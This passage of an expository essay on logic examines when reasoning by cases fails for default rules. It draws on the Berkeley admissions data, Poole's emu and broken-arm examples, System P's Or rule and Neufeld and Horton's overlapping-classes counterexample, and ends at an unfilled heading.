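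Neufeld and Horton point out that one can construct a cleaner version, in which each college treats men and women fairly but the campus figures suggest that women need higher marks to get in. This happens if most women apply to the most competitive colleges. The calculation above is a version of this, although it concerns admission rates and not marks. Men and women have the same admission rate in each of the six departments, but men's overall rate is well above women's.

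The real data also contain a complete reversal without departments C and E. Women had the higher admission rate in each of the remaining four departments, but together these departments admitted 1,025 of 2,175 men (47 per cent) and 261 of 849 women (31 per cent).

### The departments as cases

These four departments provide the premises for an argument by cases. Each premise is a generalisation with many exceptions, as default rules are, because plenty of men got into department A and some women did not:

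In department A, women are more likely than men to gain admission

In department B, women are more likely than men to gain admission

In department D, women are more likely than men to gain admission

In department F, women are more likely than men to gain admission

Every applicant applied to A, B, D or F

therefore, among these applicants, women are more likely than men to gain admission

All the premises are true of the applicants to these four departments, and the conclusion is false. Someone who knew which of the four an applicant had applied to would always give a woman better odds of admission than a man, but someone who knew only that it was one of the four should give a man better odds.

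The premises appear to share a conclusion because they all use the phrase "more likely than men", but the phrase refers to different men in each department. Department A admitted 82 per cent of women and 62 per cent of men, while department F admitted 7 per cent of women and 6 per cent of men. The conclusion compares all the women with all the men, so it compares many women who applied to F with many men who applied to A, which none of the premises does.

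A rule that makes no comparison between groups works differently. In each of departments C, D, E and F, most women who applied were unsuccessful, so most women who applied to the four departments combined were also unsuccessful, because an overall rate must lie within the range of the rates it averages. The Berkeley data therefore show that comparative default-like statements can fail when we join cases, but they are not a counterexample for every reading of "typically".

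People can also make the same faulty step in reverse, inferring from unequal overall admission rates that at least one department is unfair. Hammel started from a gap in the campus totals and looked for a department that had caused it. That search makes sense if one believes that fair departments must produce equal rates overall. But that belief is itself an argument by cases, since it goes from "men and women have equal chances" in each department to the same conclusion for the whole campus.

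## Why default logics were given proof by cases

In the 1980s, several designers of default logics, which are logics for rules with exceptions, added proof by cases because Reiter's rules, in their usual form, could not yield some conclusions that seemed obvious. Anyone who knew of examples like the Berkeley admissions data might hesitate to do this, since women had better odds of admission than men in each of four departments but worse odds in the four combined.

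### Emus and ostriches

In a 1988 paper, Poole supposed that emus typically run, that ostriches typically run, and that all we know about Polly is that she is an emu or an ostrich. Proof by cases gives the seemingly obvious answer that she runs.

In prerequisite form, the two rules are

emu : run / run

ostrich : run / run

Reiter's construction starts from the only fact, that Polly is an emu or an ostrich. The first rule's prerequisite is that she is an emu, and the second's is that she is an ostrich. Neither prerequisite follows from the fact, so neither rule applies, even though nothing counts against her running. The only extension is the set of classical consequences of "emu or ostrich", which leaves open whether Polly runs.

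One can also write the same knowledge in consequent form:

: emu → run / emu → run

: ostrich → run / ostrich → run

The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of classical logic, and nothing comes before the colon because these rules have no prerequisite. The first rule means "if it is consistent to assume that Polly runs if she is an emu, infer that she runs if she is an emu". Both conditionals are consistent with the fact and with each other, so the first step of the construction adds both. The next step adds their classical consequences, including that Polly runs, because proof by cases is valid in classical logic.

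Poole had already built a system, Theorist, that works in much this way. The user lists facts and possible hypotheses, and one may assume any set of hypotheses consistent with the facts. According to a history of Theorist on a University of British Columbia page, Poole, Randy Goebel and Romas Aleliunas started the project in 1984 because they wanted something simpler than the non-monotonic logics of the day. Poole later proved that Theorist corresponds exactly to the part of Reiter's logic that uses only rules with no prerequisite and with a justification that is the same as the conclusion.

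Poole called the result of prerequisite form "unintuitive". Neufeld and Horton agreed with him about Polly but constructed an example in which the same step gives the wrong answer.

### A bird that is not an emu

Consequent form has a side effect. Suppose the rules are

: bird → fly / bird → fly

: emu → not fly / emu → not fly

and one learns that Polly is a bird. One may assume both conditionals, since they are consistent with that fact. The first gives the conclusion that she flies. By the second, she would not fly if she were an emu, so she is not an emu. With the same rules in prerequisite form, one would conclude that she flies and nothing more, because the emu rule applies only to something already known to be an emu.

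Neufeld and Horton describe this step as a default version of proof by contradiction and do not find it unreasonable. But conclusions of this kind caused the trouble in Poole's canary example.

The side effect comes from contraposition, the classical principle that "if A then C" implies "if not C then not A". *Reasoning by cases in Default Logic* (Roos, 1998) gives an example where this is unwanted. Suppose the rule is that people who are not drunk may drive. If John may not drive, contraposition implies that he is drunk, but he might just not have a licence.

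Consequent form also changes what a default means. Kraus and colleagues distinguish "if A, normally C" from "normally, if A then C", and a default in consequent form is closer to the second, which is weaker. The second is automatically true when A is normally false. For example, "normally, if it is a penguin, it flies" holds merely because most things are not penguins, and it gives no information about what penguins do.

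### Matt's broken arm

Reiter's logic offers a way to avoid the side effect. In a semi-normal default, the justification contains the conclusion and something more. For example:

bird : fly and not emu / fly

The rule reads "if something is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that it flies and is not an emu, infer that it flies". If we know only that Polly is a bird, we conclude that she flies and leave open whether she is an emu. If we know that she is an emu, the rule does not apply.

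Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, shows what can go wrong. People can normally use their left arm unless it is broken, and likewise their right arm:

: left arm usable and left arm not broken / left arm usable

: right arm usable and right arm not broken / right arm usable

We remember seeing Matt with a broken arm but can't remember which one, so our only fact is "left arm broken or right arm broken". Suppose we guess an extension that contains this fact along with "left arm usable" and "right arm usable". The right arm could be the broken one, so nothing in the extension contradicts the assumption that the left arm is usable and not broken, and the first rule applies. The second rule applies to the right arm in the same way. The guess therefore passes Reiter's check, and we conclude that Matt can use both arms, although we know that one of them is broken.

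Reiter's definition checks each justification against the extension separately. Here each justification is consistent with the extension, but together they contradict the fact that at least one arm is broken. The first rule depends on the left arm not being broken, and the second on the right arm not being broken, but neither assumption is added to the extension, where it could block the other rule.

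The conclusion that both arms are usable also fails a test by cases. If we knew that Matt's left arm was broken, we would conclude only that he could use the right one, and vice versa. The conclusion therefore follows from "one or the other is broken" but from neither case alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a principle that forbids this, disjunctive rationality. Under this principle, a conclusion that follows from "A or B" must follow from A alone or from B alone.

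One remedy is to add each rule's hidden assumption to its conclusion, so that the conclusions become "left arm usable and not broken" and "right arm usable and not broken". Applying either rule then blocks the other, which gives two extensions, one in which Matt can use his left arm and one in which he can use his right. Both contain "at least one arm is usable", as they should. But in the bird example, the same remedy again lets us conclude that Polly is not an emu.

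Poole argued that a designer has three options for any default with exceptions. The first is to conclude only that Polly flies or is an emu, but then the designer can never use "birds fly" for its original purpose. The second is to conclude that she flies without taking a view on whether she is an emu, which leads to the mistake about Matt's arms. The third is to conclude both that she flies and that she is not an emu, which leads to the trouble with the canary. Poole doubted that any technical repair would handle both the arms and the birds, because the two examples have nearly the same structure but we expect different answers.

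Not every semi-normal default should record its assumptions. Poole's later paper discusses the rule that someone should be a suspect if they have a motive and, for all we know, are guilty. Pete and Mary both have motives, and we learn that one of them is innocent but not which one. Both should remain suspects. The argument has the same form as the one about Matt's arms, but here it gives the right answer because the rule is about the limits of our knowledge, so a person stays a suspect until we can rule them out. Poole thought such rules were uncommon.

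### Proof by cases as a law of the logic

Other logicians made proof by cases part of the logic itself, so that it did not depend on how one writes the rules. Neufeld and Horton quote two versions. In 1987 James Delgrande published a logic of typical properties in which a ⇒ c means, roughly, that a's are typically c. One of its axioms is

if a ⇒ c and b ⇒ c, then (a or b) ⇒ c

With proof by cases, we can combine "emus typically run" and "ostriches typically run" into a new default, "things that are emus or ostriches typically run", which applies to Polly directly.

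Hector Geffner's system of 1988 has a rule of inference instead:

if H follows from Γ and H′, and H follows from Γ and H″, then H follows from Γ and "H′ or H″"

Here Γ is the rest of what one knows, and "follows" means that one may conclude H tentatively. The rule combines two pieces of reasoning rather than two defaults, so the reasoning from "emu" to "runs" could take one step and the reasoning from "ostrich" to "runs" could take several.

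The best-known version is the Or rule of System P, which Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor published in 1990:

if A, normally C

if B, normally C

therefore, if A or B, normally C

They took "if A, normally C" to mean that, if A is true, one is willing to jump to the conclusion that C is true. They then asked which rules any reasonable collection of such statements should obey, whatever system produced it. System P, which they treated as central, contains the Or rule along with milder principles such as cautious monotony. Under cautious monotony, someone who would conclude both C and D from A should not give up C on learning D. The philosopher Ernest Adams had already arrived at the same system starting from probability.

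The models that Kraus and his colleagues used help explain the appeal of the Or rule. Each model contains possible situations, some more normal than others. "If A, normally C" holds when C is true in all the most normal situations in which A is true. Suppose A is true in one of the most normal situations in which "A or B" is true. No situation in which A is true can be more normal than this one, because "A or B" would be true there too. So this is one of the most normal situations in which A is true, and C is true in it. The same argument works if B is true instead.

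The proof depends on ranking all situations on a single scale of normality and considering only the most normal ones, regardless of how many situations there are of each kind. The reversals at Berkeley depended entirely on such numbers, so the proof does not justify proof by cases for defaults that summarise frequencies.

In System P, the Or rule also leads to the conclusion that a bird is normally not an emu. Suppose that emus are birds, that birds normally fly and that emus normally don't. If something is an emu, then the statement "it is not an emu or it does not fly" is normally true, because emus normally don't fly. If something is a bird but not an emu, the statement is always true. Every bird falls under one of these two cases, so by the Or rule the statement is normally true of birds. Since birds also normally fly, it follows that a bird is normally not an emu.

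However, System P does not allow contraposition in general, so it does not follow that John must be drunk. The conclusion about emus is also easier to accept in this setting, because it is a claim about what to expect of birds and follows from two other claims of the same kind.

### Repairing Reiter's rules

Another line of work kept Reiter's rules and extensions and tried to add reasoning by cases. Roos describes several attempts. Philippe Besnard and two colleagues proposed consequent form for this purpose in 1983, and it brought contraposition with it. In 1988 Kurt Konolige suggested a rule with a weaker conclusion than justification:

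: fly / bird → fly

If we know that a creature does not fly, the justification fails, and we cannot conclude that it is not a bird. But Yves Moinard found that contraposition could still occur indirectly. Suppose we write the rules "birds normally fly" and "birds normally nest in trees" in this way, and we know that some creature either does not fly or does not nest in trees. Each justification is consistent with that, so we infer both "if it is a bird, it flies" and "if it is a bird, it nests in trees". It follows that the creature is not a bird.

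Moinard and Frans Voorbraak independently arrived at a form that avoids this:

: bird and fly / bird → fly

The rule now applies only if the creature could be a bird that flies. Once we have inferred that it flies if it is a bird, it cannot be a bird that nests in trees, given what we were told, so the second rule does not apply and we no longer conclude that it is not a bird. This form still works for Polly, since she could be an emu that runs or an ostrich that runs.

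Michael Gelfond and three colleagues took a different approach in 1991, which they called disjunctive default logic. It adds a new way to state alternatives, written A | B, which requires every extension to contain A or to contain B. An extension can contain an ordinary "A or B" without containing either part. If we state that Polly is an emu | an ostrich, there are two extensions, one with "emu" and one with "ostrich". Each satisfies the prerequisite of one rule, so both contain "run", even though the rules are in prerequisite form. The logic also handles Matt's arms correctly. In one extension his left arm is broken and his right arm is usable, and in the other it is the reverse.

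Roos objected that one would have to rewrite every disjunction in this way, including hidden ones such as "not both A and B", which means "not A or not B". Moreover, default rules are supposed to express general knowledge, but in this system they would also have to express particular facts, such as what we remember about Matt.

### Conclusions that reasoning by cases should remove

Roos's own proposal starts from the objection that nearly all the earlier repairs were designed to add conclusions, while reasoning by cases should sometimes remove them. Suppose we know that a bird is a penguin or an eagle. We can't prove that it is a penguin, so under the translations of Moinard and Voorbraak the rule "birds fly" still applies, and we conclude that the bird flies. Roos thinks we should not draw this conclusion, because it fails if the bird is a penguin.

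The complaint is more persuasive when more is at stake. People who injure others should normally be punished, but not if they acted in self-defence, and someone who was dragged into a fight was normally acting in self-defence. John has injured Peter, and a reliable witness testifies that either John or Paul was dragged into the fight. This does not prove that it was John, so the exception does not apply, and we conclude that John should be punished, though he may be innocent.

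Roos therefore treats every disjunction as describing possible extensions, without requiring a special symbol. Roos defines an extension as a set of simple statements, such as "John acted in self-defence", or their negations, together with everything that follows from them. So an extension that contains "A or B" must contain enough simple statements to settle which alternative it relies on. We accept a conclusion only if it is in every extension. For John there are two extensions, one in which he deserves punishment and one in which he does not, so we draw no conclusion about punishment until we know more. For Polly, both extensions contain "run".

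The definition has to exclude irrelevant cases. "Tweety is an exceptional bird or not an exceptional bird" is always true, and if we could split it into two cases, we could block any rule about birds. "Tweety is a bird" also implies "Tweety is a bird or an exceptional bird". Roos therefore allows only the smallest sets that satisfy the conditions, so a case can't add an assumption that the facts don't require. The resulting logic satisfies only a restricted version of the Or rule, and cautious monotony fails in it, as it does in Reiter's logic.

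This approach has other drawbacks. In classical logic "if A then C" is equivalent to "not A or C", but here the second form would split the reasoning into two cases, so one has to write every strict conditional as a pair of inference rules. In addition, some sets of rules that have an extension under Reiter's definition have none under Roos's.

The penguin or eagle example is less clear than Roos suggests. Roos reports that some researchers at a 1995 workshop would conclude that the bird flies, because being a penguin is more exceptional than being an eagle. If we met such a bird in a place with a hundred eagles for every penguin, guessing that it flies would be better. Under Roos's rule, any case can block a conclusion, however unlikely that case is. That makes sense when deciding whether to punish someone, but in other settings it can discard useful information.

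### Arguments with hypothetical parts

Beirlaen, Heyninck and Straßer (2017), in *Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation*, built reasoning by cases into a system that compares arguments. The system constructs arguments from facts and default rules, and one argument attacks another if it contradicts one of the other's tentative conclusions. The system then looks for sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that defend against every attack from outside. An argument by cases combines an argument for "A or B", a hypothetical argument from A to C, and another from B to C.

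An argument from the facts can attack a hypothetical argument, but not vice versa. This matters in a variant of Poole's example, where we know that Matt's left or right arm is broken and that he writes legibly. People who write legibly normally don't have a broken right arm. In the argumentation system, we conclude that his right arm is not broken, and therefore that his left arm is. Merely supposing that his right arm is broken can't defeat this argument.

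Disjunctive default logic and Roos's definition both give the same two extensions. In one, the left arm is broken and the right arm is not. In the other, the right arm is broken, which blocks the rule about writing. Since the left arm is broken in only one extension, we can't conclude which arm is broken. Reiter's original logic, which does not split the disjunctive fact into cases, supports the conclusion that the left arm is broken. The argumentation system seems to do better than its rivals here, since legible writing is evidence about which arm is broken, and we should be able to use that evidence before we consider the cases separately.

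The system also differs from approaches that rely on the Or rule. Beirlaen and his colleagues give an abstract example, which a story can illustrate. Anna will come by train or by car. If she comes by train, she will normally catch the six o'clock, and people who catch the six o'clock are normally in time for dinner. If she drives, she will normally be in time too. But there is a strike, and on strike days she normally does not catch the six o'clock.

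If we add the Or rule to an argumentation system and allow conclusions to be weakened, we can infer that, since Anna is coming by train or by car, she will be on the six o'clock or in time for dinner. People on the six o'clock are normally in time, so she will be in time either way. This argument never includes the claim that she is on the six o'clock, so the argument from the strike does not contradict any of its steps. Even if we learn that Anna is not driving, the conclusion that she will be in time still stands, although neither route now supports it. In the system of Beirlaen and colleagues, by contrast, the argument from the strike attacks the hypothetical argument about the train, and the whole argument by cases fails.

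They describe their rule as cautious because a successful attack on one case is enough to defeat the argument. They planned a more permissive version in which an opponent would have to defeat every case. Their 2017 system also has no priorities among rules, so it can't yet rank a rule about emus above one about birds.

Researchers still disagree about a related kind of reasoning, in which the cases come from conflicting defaults rather than a stated fact. The encyclopedia's entry on non-monotonic logic, revised in 2024, extends the example of the man who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically doves, Republicans are typically hawks, and both doves and hawks are typically politically active. The defaults support two incompatible accounts of the man, called extensions, and he is politically active in both. Logicians call this a floating conclusion because it holds in every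 extension but no single undisputed argument supports it. John Horty argued in 1994 that one should accept such conclusions when they are valuable and mistakes do little harm, and avoid them when mistakes do serious harm.

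## The arts and science students: a counterexample to proof by cases

Neufeld and Horton's counterexample to proof by cases involves eight students and two classes. Both classes are core courses for science students, so three science students take both. Each class also has two arts students who take only that class. A fourth science student takes neither.

| | Science students | Arts students | Share of science students |
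|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 (60%) |
| Class 2 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 (60%) |
| Class 1 or class 2 | 3 | 4 | 3/7 (43%) |
| Everyone | 4 | 4 | 1/2 (50%) |

The rule "students in class 1 are typically science students" looks reasonable, since three of the five are, and the same goes for class 2. Proof by cases then implies that a student in class 1 or class 2 is typically a science student. But four of the seven students in the two classes are arts students.

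In consequent form, we can assume both "if the student is in class 1, the student studies science" and "if the student is in class 2, the student studies science", and conclude that the student studies science. Delgrande's axiom, Geffner's rule and the Or rule of System P give the same answer. In prerequisite form, neither rule applies when all we know is that the student is in class 1 or class 2, so Reiter's logic gives no answer. Poole found the lack of a conclusion unintuitive in the case of Polly, who is an emu or an ostrich, but here it avoids a mistake.

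### Counting the shared students once

The two class lists have ten names in total, and six of them (60 per cent) belong to science students. But there are only three science students, each listed twice because they take both classes. No arts student is listed twice, so the lists cover seven people, three of whom are science students.

At Berkeley, an overall admission rate had to lie within the range of the departments' rates, because each application counted in one department only. The share for the two classes can fall below the share in each of them because the classes overlap. Ordinary averaging works again if we divide the seven students into parts that do not overlap. Three take both classes, and all of them are science students. Two take only class 1 and two take only class 2, and none of these four is a science student. The average is

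1 × 3/7 + 0 × 2/7 + 0 × 2/7 = 3/7

The example also shows what is wrong with the idea that it is pointless to wait and find out which alternative is true. Suppose we know that Kim is in one of the classes, and we ask whether Kim is in class 1. If the answer is yes, Kim is one of five students, three of whom study science. If the answer is no, Kim is one of the two students who take only class 2, and both study arts. The answer "no" therefore tells us more than "Kim is in class 2", which on its own would leave the chance of science at three in five. The two possible answers average out correctly:

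5/7 × 3/5 + 2/7 × 0 = 3/7

### What "typically" means in the example

If "typically" means "in most cases", the example already works, because three-fifths is more than half and three-sevenths is less. Neufeld and Horton mainly used a weaker reading. They said that A favours C when C is more probable given A than in the whole population:

p(C | A) > p(C)

They took the word "favours" from the mathematician Kai Lai Chung, and regarded favouring as the weakest probabilistic property that a default ought to have. Half of the eight students study science and half study arts. Each class favours science, because 60 per cent of its students study it, but the two classes together favour arts, which 57 per cent of their students study. The example includes a science student who takes neither class because otherwise the two classes together would contain everybody, and a group that contains everybody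 cannot favour anything.

Neufeld and Poole (2013), in *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*, a 1988 paper that later went online, explained why they preferred this reading. In spring most birds are nestlings that cannot yet fly, so "most birds fly" is false, but learning that an animal is a bird still makes it more likely that it flies. Similarly, people who say that Irish Canadians have red hair do not mean that most of them do. One can also check a claim about favouring by counting, whereas they knew of no default logic that described an experiment for testing whether a default is true.

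They also objected to the other readings. On the near-certainty reading, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had explored as epsilon-semantics, "birds typically fly" means that the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, can be brought as close to 1 as one likes. If nearly all birds fly and hardly any emus do, emus must be a tiny share of birds. The same is true of every other exceptional kind of bird, which brings back the problem with Poole's canary. Real frequencies are also rarely that close to 1.

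The threshold reading, which Fahiem Bacchus supported, requires only that the probability exceed a fixed value above one half. Neufeld and Poole criticize it for allowing only one step of reasoning. For example, nearly all emus are birds and most birds fly, but it doesn't follow that most emus fly.

Favouring avoids the problem with rare subclasses. Learning that something is a bird makes it more likely to be an emu, since all emus are birds. Favouring also rules out one clearly bad use of proof by cases. Suppose a default system has the rules that doves are politically active and that non-doves are politically active, where the second rule is meant for hawks. Everything is either a dove or a non-dove, so one can prove that an object is politically active without knowing anything about it. On the favouring reading, the two rules cannot both be true, because the share of politically active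 things in the whole population is an average of the shares among doves and non-doves, and so cannot be lower than both.

The weakness of this reading is that a conclusion can be favoured and still be improbable. Someone who jumped to the conclusion that an Irish Canadian had red hair would usually be wrong. Neufeld and Poole accepted this. Their system only works out whether a piece of information raises or lowers the probability of a conclusion, and does not jump to the conclusion itself.

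A counterexample for such a weak reading may not work for stronger ones, because a stronger reading makes both the premises and the conclusion harder to satisfy. But the students are also a counterexample when "typically" means "in most cases". The authors' critics asked whether similar examples exist when it means a much higher share of cases.

### How one meets the student

One objection to the example is that we should imagine entering a classroom first. Whichever class it is, three of the five students study science, so the typical student we meet is a science student. This is correct, but it assumes that we pick a class first and then a student from it.

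Suppose we toss a coin to choose a class and then pick one of its five students at random. Each arts student has a 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 chance of being picked. Each of the three science students has a 1/5 chance, because they are in both classes. The chance of picking a science student is therefore 3/5. If we instead pick at random from a list of all seven students, the chance is 3/7.

Neufeld and Horton also imagine meeting a student from a group that members of both classes have formed to complain that the courses are too technical. We would then expect a typical member of the group to be an arts student, though again all we know about the student's class is that it is one of the two. If all four arts students and one science student joined, the chance of meeting an arts student would be 4/5.

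Someone in an unmarked classroom thus knows both that the student is in class 1 or class 2 and that they found the student by way of a class, which makes students in both classes twice as likely to turn up as the others. "Class 1 or class 2" fits all these situations, so a logic that works only from this description cannot tell them apart. The authors ask designers of default logics whether they want to know (a) that class 1 favours science or class 2 favours science, or (b) that "class 1 or class 2" favours science. In the example, (a) is true and (b) is false.

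They connected this with a remark by the mathematician Koopman (1940), in *The Bases of Probability*, that one must not confuse an asserted disjunction with a disjoined assertion. Asserting a disjunction means saying that "A or B" is true, whereas a disjoined assertion means that we can assert A or we can assert B. Someone who picks Kim's name from the combined list can assert "Kim is in class 1 or class 2", but can assert neither "Kim is in class 1" nor "Kim is in class 2".

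Koopman made the remark while discussing an axiom that is itself a kind of proof by cases. According to the axiom, if an event is no more probable than some standard assuming b is true, and no more probable than that standard assuming b is false, then it is no more probable than the standard when we assume nothing about b. The axiom is needed because this doesn't follow just from the fact that b is either true or false. If that fact were enough, the same reasoning would show that the probability of a coin landing heads can never be one half, since the coin will either land heads, in which case the probability is 1, or not, in which case it is 0. Beginners sometimes object to probability in this way. The mistake is to go from "it is certain that the coin will land heads or not" to "either it is certain that the coin will land heads, or it is certain that it will not".

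Koopman nevertheless kept the principle as an axiom, and stated a theorem that extends it to any number of mutually exclusive cases. The two classes of students are not mutually exclusive. Koopman was thus criticizing a bad argument for a principle that is acceptable when the cases exclude each other, while the student example shows that the conclusion can be false when they overlap.

Disjunctive default logic has a symbol for alternatives, "|", that can express something close to a disjoined assertion. If we write "class 1 | class 2", the rules for the classes give "science" in both extensions, which is a reasonable answer for someone who has walked into an unknown classroom. Beirlaen and colleagues note that the symbol can also appear in the conclusion of a default, so one could write a rule that a student carrying a certain textbook is typically in class 1 | class 2. But whoever writes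 the rule must still decide whether the symbol is appropriate, which depends on how one came across the student.

### Shares far from one half

People also told Neufeld and Horton that the probabilities in the example were too close to one half to be interesting. Neufeld and Horton replied with a way to make the probabilities as extreme as one likes.

With "and" in place of "or", two groups are enough for a counterexample. Suppose 9,900 people take one medicine, 9,900 take another, and 100 of these people take both. Of those 100, 99 fall ill, and nobody else does. Then 99 per cent of the people on either medicine stay well, but only 1 per cent of the people on both do. Designers of default logics already accepted that two facts together can support a different conclusion from either fact alone, as with birds and emus. The authors asked whether the same is true of "or".

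With "or", one needs more classes. Suppose k science students take every one of n classes, and each class also has one arts student who takes no other class. Then

p(science | class i) = k / (k + 1)

p(science | any of the n classes) = k / (k + n)

To make the share in each class at least v₁, and the share in all the classes together at most v₂, one chooses

k ≥ v₁ / (1 − v₁)

n ≥ k(1 − v₂) / v₂

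For science students to make up 99 per cent of each class and 1 per cent of all the classes together, k must be 0.99/0.01 = 99 and n must be 99 × 0.99/0.01 = 9,801. The same 99 science students take every class, and each class has one arts student, who takes no other. The classes together therefore have 99 science students and 9,801 arts students, so 1 per cent of the 9,900 study science. If the university also has 9,702 science students who take none of these classes, half of all its students study science. Being in any one class is then strong evidence that a student studies science, but being in at least one of them is strong evidence that the student studies arts.

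No real university has 9,801 classes with the same 99 students in each, but the numbers also fit a café with 99 regulars who come every day and one stranger a day who never returns. On any given day, 99 of the 100 customers are regulars. After 9,801 days, or nearly 27 years, 99 per cent of the people who have been there are strangers. So the customers on each day are typically regulars, but the people who came on at least one day are typically not.

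The effect depends heavily on the number of cases, however. With 99 shared science students and two classes, the combined share is 99 of 101, or 98 per cent, barely lower than the 99 per cent in each class. It takes 99 classes to bring the combined share down to one half. The construction therefore does little to weaken an argument from two alternatives that each have very few exceptions.

Neufeld and Horton concluded that they could construct a counterexample to any reading of defaults as high probabilities. They are right about any fixed share, whether 99 per cent or 99.9999 per cent. But on the near-certainty reading, the number of cases stays the same while the exceptions become as rare as one likes. If 100 million science students took all 9,801 classes, they would make up more than 99.99 per cent of the students in them. So no fixed number of classes can give a counterexample of this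 kind on that reading.

### Whether the example is contrived

Neufeld and Horton replied to the complaint that the example was contrived by saying that someone would eventually find a better one. By 1988, only eight years after non-monotonic logic had its special journal issue, Henry Kyburg had pointed out that the new logics contained the lottery paradox. Each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, but someone who therefore believes that each ticket will lose has to believe that no ticket will win.

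They also cited real instances of Simpson's paradox, including the Berkeley admissions and a collection of examples that Clifford Wagner published in 1982. These are weaker support than they seem, because the Berkeley departments, for instance, do not overlap. The café example is closer to the student example. Its pattern should be common wherever a few people turn up repeatedly and many others turn up once, as at clinics, libraries or public meetings.

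The example also does not depend on exact numbers. In a large university with the same proportions, a few students could change subject or class without any of the shares crossing one half. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* contains a similar result for a different rule of acceptance.

On that rule, which the 2025 paper examines in detail, one accepts a claim only if its probability is above a threshold and would stay there after one learned anything compatible with the claim. For any threshold, the Or rule fails throughout a region of probability distributions, so small changes to the numbers do not remove the failure. The Or rule can fail even when the two cases exclude each other and cover every possibility. These results make it harder to dismiss such failures as numerical accidents, but they do not show how often the failures occur in situations that people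 actually reason about.

Neufeld and Horton report that Pearl (1989), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, objected on practical grounds that these counterexamples are unimportant in most domains. They allowed that this might be true, but they wanted a system whose statements one can test and whose inferences are sound, even if it lost some inferences that seem desirable. Proof by cases gives the right answer about Polly and the wrong one about the students, so the choice depends partly on whether one would rather miss the first conclusion or draw the second. A designer who knows that the alternatives seldom overlap can reasonably side with Pearl.

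### The relation to Simpson's paradox

The online index rankdblp lists the 1989 paper with the subtitle "Simpson's Paradox in Default Logic". The connection is close, but the students are not an instance of the paradox. The table below shows how many students in each group study science, with class 1 in the role of the treatment and class 2 in the role of the patient's sex:

| | In class 1 | Not in class 1 |
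|---|---|---|
| In class 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Not in class 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| All students | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

Among the members of class 2, those who also take class 1 are more likely to study science (100 per cent against 0). Among the other students, those who take class 1 are less likely to study science (0 per cent against 100). In a Simpson reversal, the association has the same direction in both groups and a different one in the total. Here the association has opposite directions in the two groups, so the total, in which class 1 is positively associated with science, differs in direction from only one of them. This table therefore does not fall under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's category of association reversal.

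This holds for any choice of numbers. Suppose that each class favours science but the two together favour arts. The combined group consists of class 2 and the students who take only class 1. Class 2 has an above-average share of science students and the combined group has a below-average share, so the students who take only class 1 must have a below-average share. Students who take neither class must have an above-average share, to balance the combined group. Among students outside class 2, taking class 1 is therefore always associated with arts.

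Inside class 2, taking class 1 always goes with being a science student. By the same reasoning, the share of science students is below average among those who take only class 2 but above average in class 2 as a whole, so the students who take both classes must raise it. Any example of this kind therefore has opposite associations inside and outside class 2, whereas a Simpson reversal needs the association to have the same direction in both.

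The connection Neufeld and Horton had in mind relies on work by Chung and Colin Blyth. Chung showed in 1942 that two events can each make a third more probable even though both occurring makes it less probable. He also showed that this can happen with at least one of them occurring. In 1973 Blyth pointed out that these results are closely related to Simpson's paradox. In each, two comparisons of probabilities seem to settle another but do not.

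The cases fail to settle the overall question for different reasons in the two examples. In Simpson's paradox, the standard of comparison changes from one case to the next, as when women at Berkeley compete with different men in each department, though the cases do not overlap. In the students' example, the cases overlap, though the standard is always the 50 per cent of all students who study science.

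Chung's two patterns cannot occur together. The proof uses the fact that favouring works in both directions: if class 1 favours science, then science students are more likely than students in general to be in class 1. Writing S for science and C₁ and C₂ for the classes,

p(C₁ and C₂ | S) + p(C₁ or C₂ | S) = p(C₁ | S) + p(C₂ | S)

p(C₁ and C₂) + p(C₁ or C₂) = p(C₁) + p(C₂)

Both lines hold because adding the two classes counts the students in both twice. Each class favours science, so the right-hand side of the upper line is larger than that of the lower one. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so at least one of "both classes" and "either class" must favour science by being more common among science students than among all students. For the eight students, the sums are 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2 among science students and 5/8 + 5/8 = 5/4 among all students. "Both classes" favours science, with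 3/4 among science students and 3/8 among all students, but "either class" does not, with 3/4 and 7/8.

Apart from rules like these, the probabilities are free to vary. With two classes, we can calculate the share of science students under nine conditions: with no information, in or out of class 1, in or out of class 2, and in each of the four cells of the table. Neufeld and Horton observed that few rules constrain the order of these nine shares, so we should expect some of the possible orders to be surprising.

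### Three possible lessons

The authors believed that at least one of three lessons must follow from the example. One is that Reiter's logic was right to give no answer about Polly in prerequisite form, and that a default reasoner must keep track of whether it knows which alternative is true or only that one of them is. Reiter's rules can express the difference. We can add a rule for the combined group:

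class 1 or class 2 : arts / arts

If we know only that a student is in one of the classes, only the rule for the combined group applies, and we conclude that the student studies arts. If we learn that the student is in class 1, the rule for class 1 applies too, and there are two extensions, as there were for Edna the emu. In consequent form, the conflict arises even before we learn which class the student is in, because we may assume either the two rules about single classes, which together imply science, or the rule about the combined group, which implies arts. The problem of choosing between extensions therefore arises with "or" as well as with "and", and Ronald Loui saw that proof by cases can conflict here with the preference for specific information.

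Another lesson is that designers of default logics must define "typically" more rigorously, including how to pick the typical member of "A or B". Neufeld and Horton wondered whether anyone could do this without borrowing random selection from probability theory. They also suggested that different default logics might suit domains with different statistical properties. Consequent form, for example, works well for emus and ostriches, since no animal is both, but badly for classes that share students.

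The remaining lesson, which they favoured, is that probability theory is the right tool for uncertain reasoning even without numbers. In Neufeld and Poole's system, one states which things favour which others, and which things are irrelevant to others once certain facts are known. The conflict over the students disappears because "class 1 favours science" and "class 1 or class 2 favours arts" are both true and describe the effects of different information.

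This approach gives up some convenient inferences. "Emus run" and "ostriches run" imply that "emu or ostrich" favours running only if we add that nothing is both. Similarly, if A favours B and B favours C, then A favours C only under some further condition, such as that A makes no difference to C once we know whether B is true. In exchange, the approach avoids conclusions that have the odds against them. Any merely probable conclusion may turn out to be wrong, but someone who uses proof by cases to guess that a student from the combined list studies science does so when the odds are four to three against it.

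## When proof by cases is safe

Whether proof by cases is safe depends on whether the cases overlap and on what "typically" means. The two classes overlap, for example, while emus and ostriches do not. "Typically" can mean near certainty, a probability that meets a fixed threshold, favouring, or, as at Berkeley, that one group does better than a rival group within each case. The rule holds under different conditions for each meaning, and the proofs are short.

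### Near certainty

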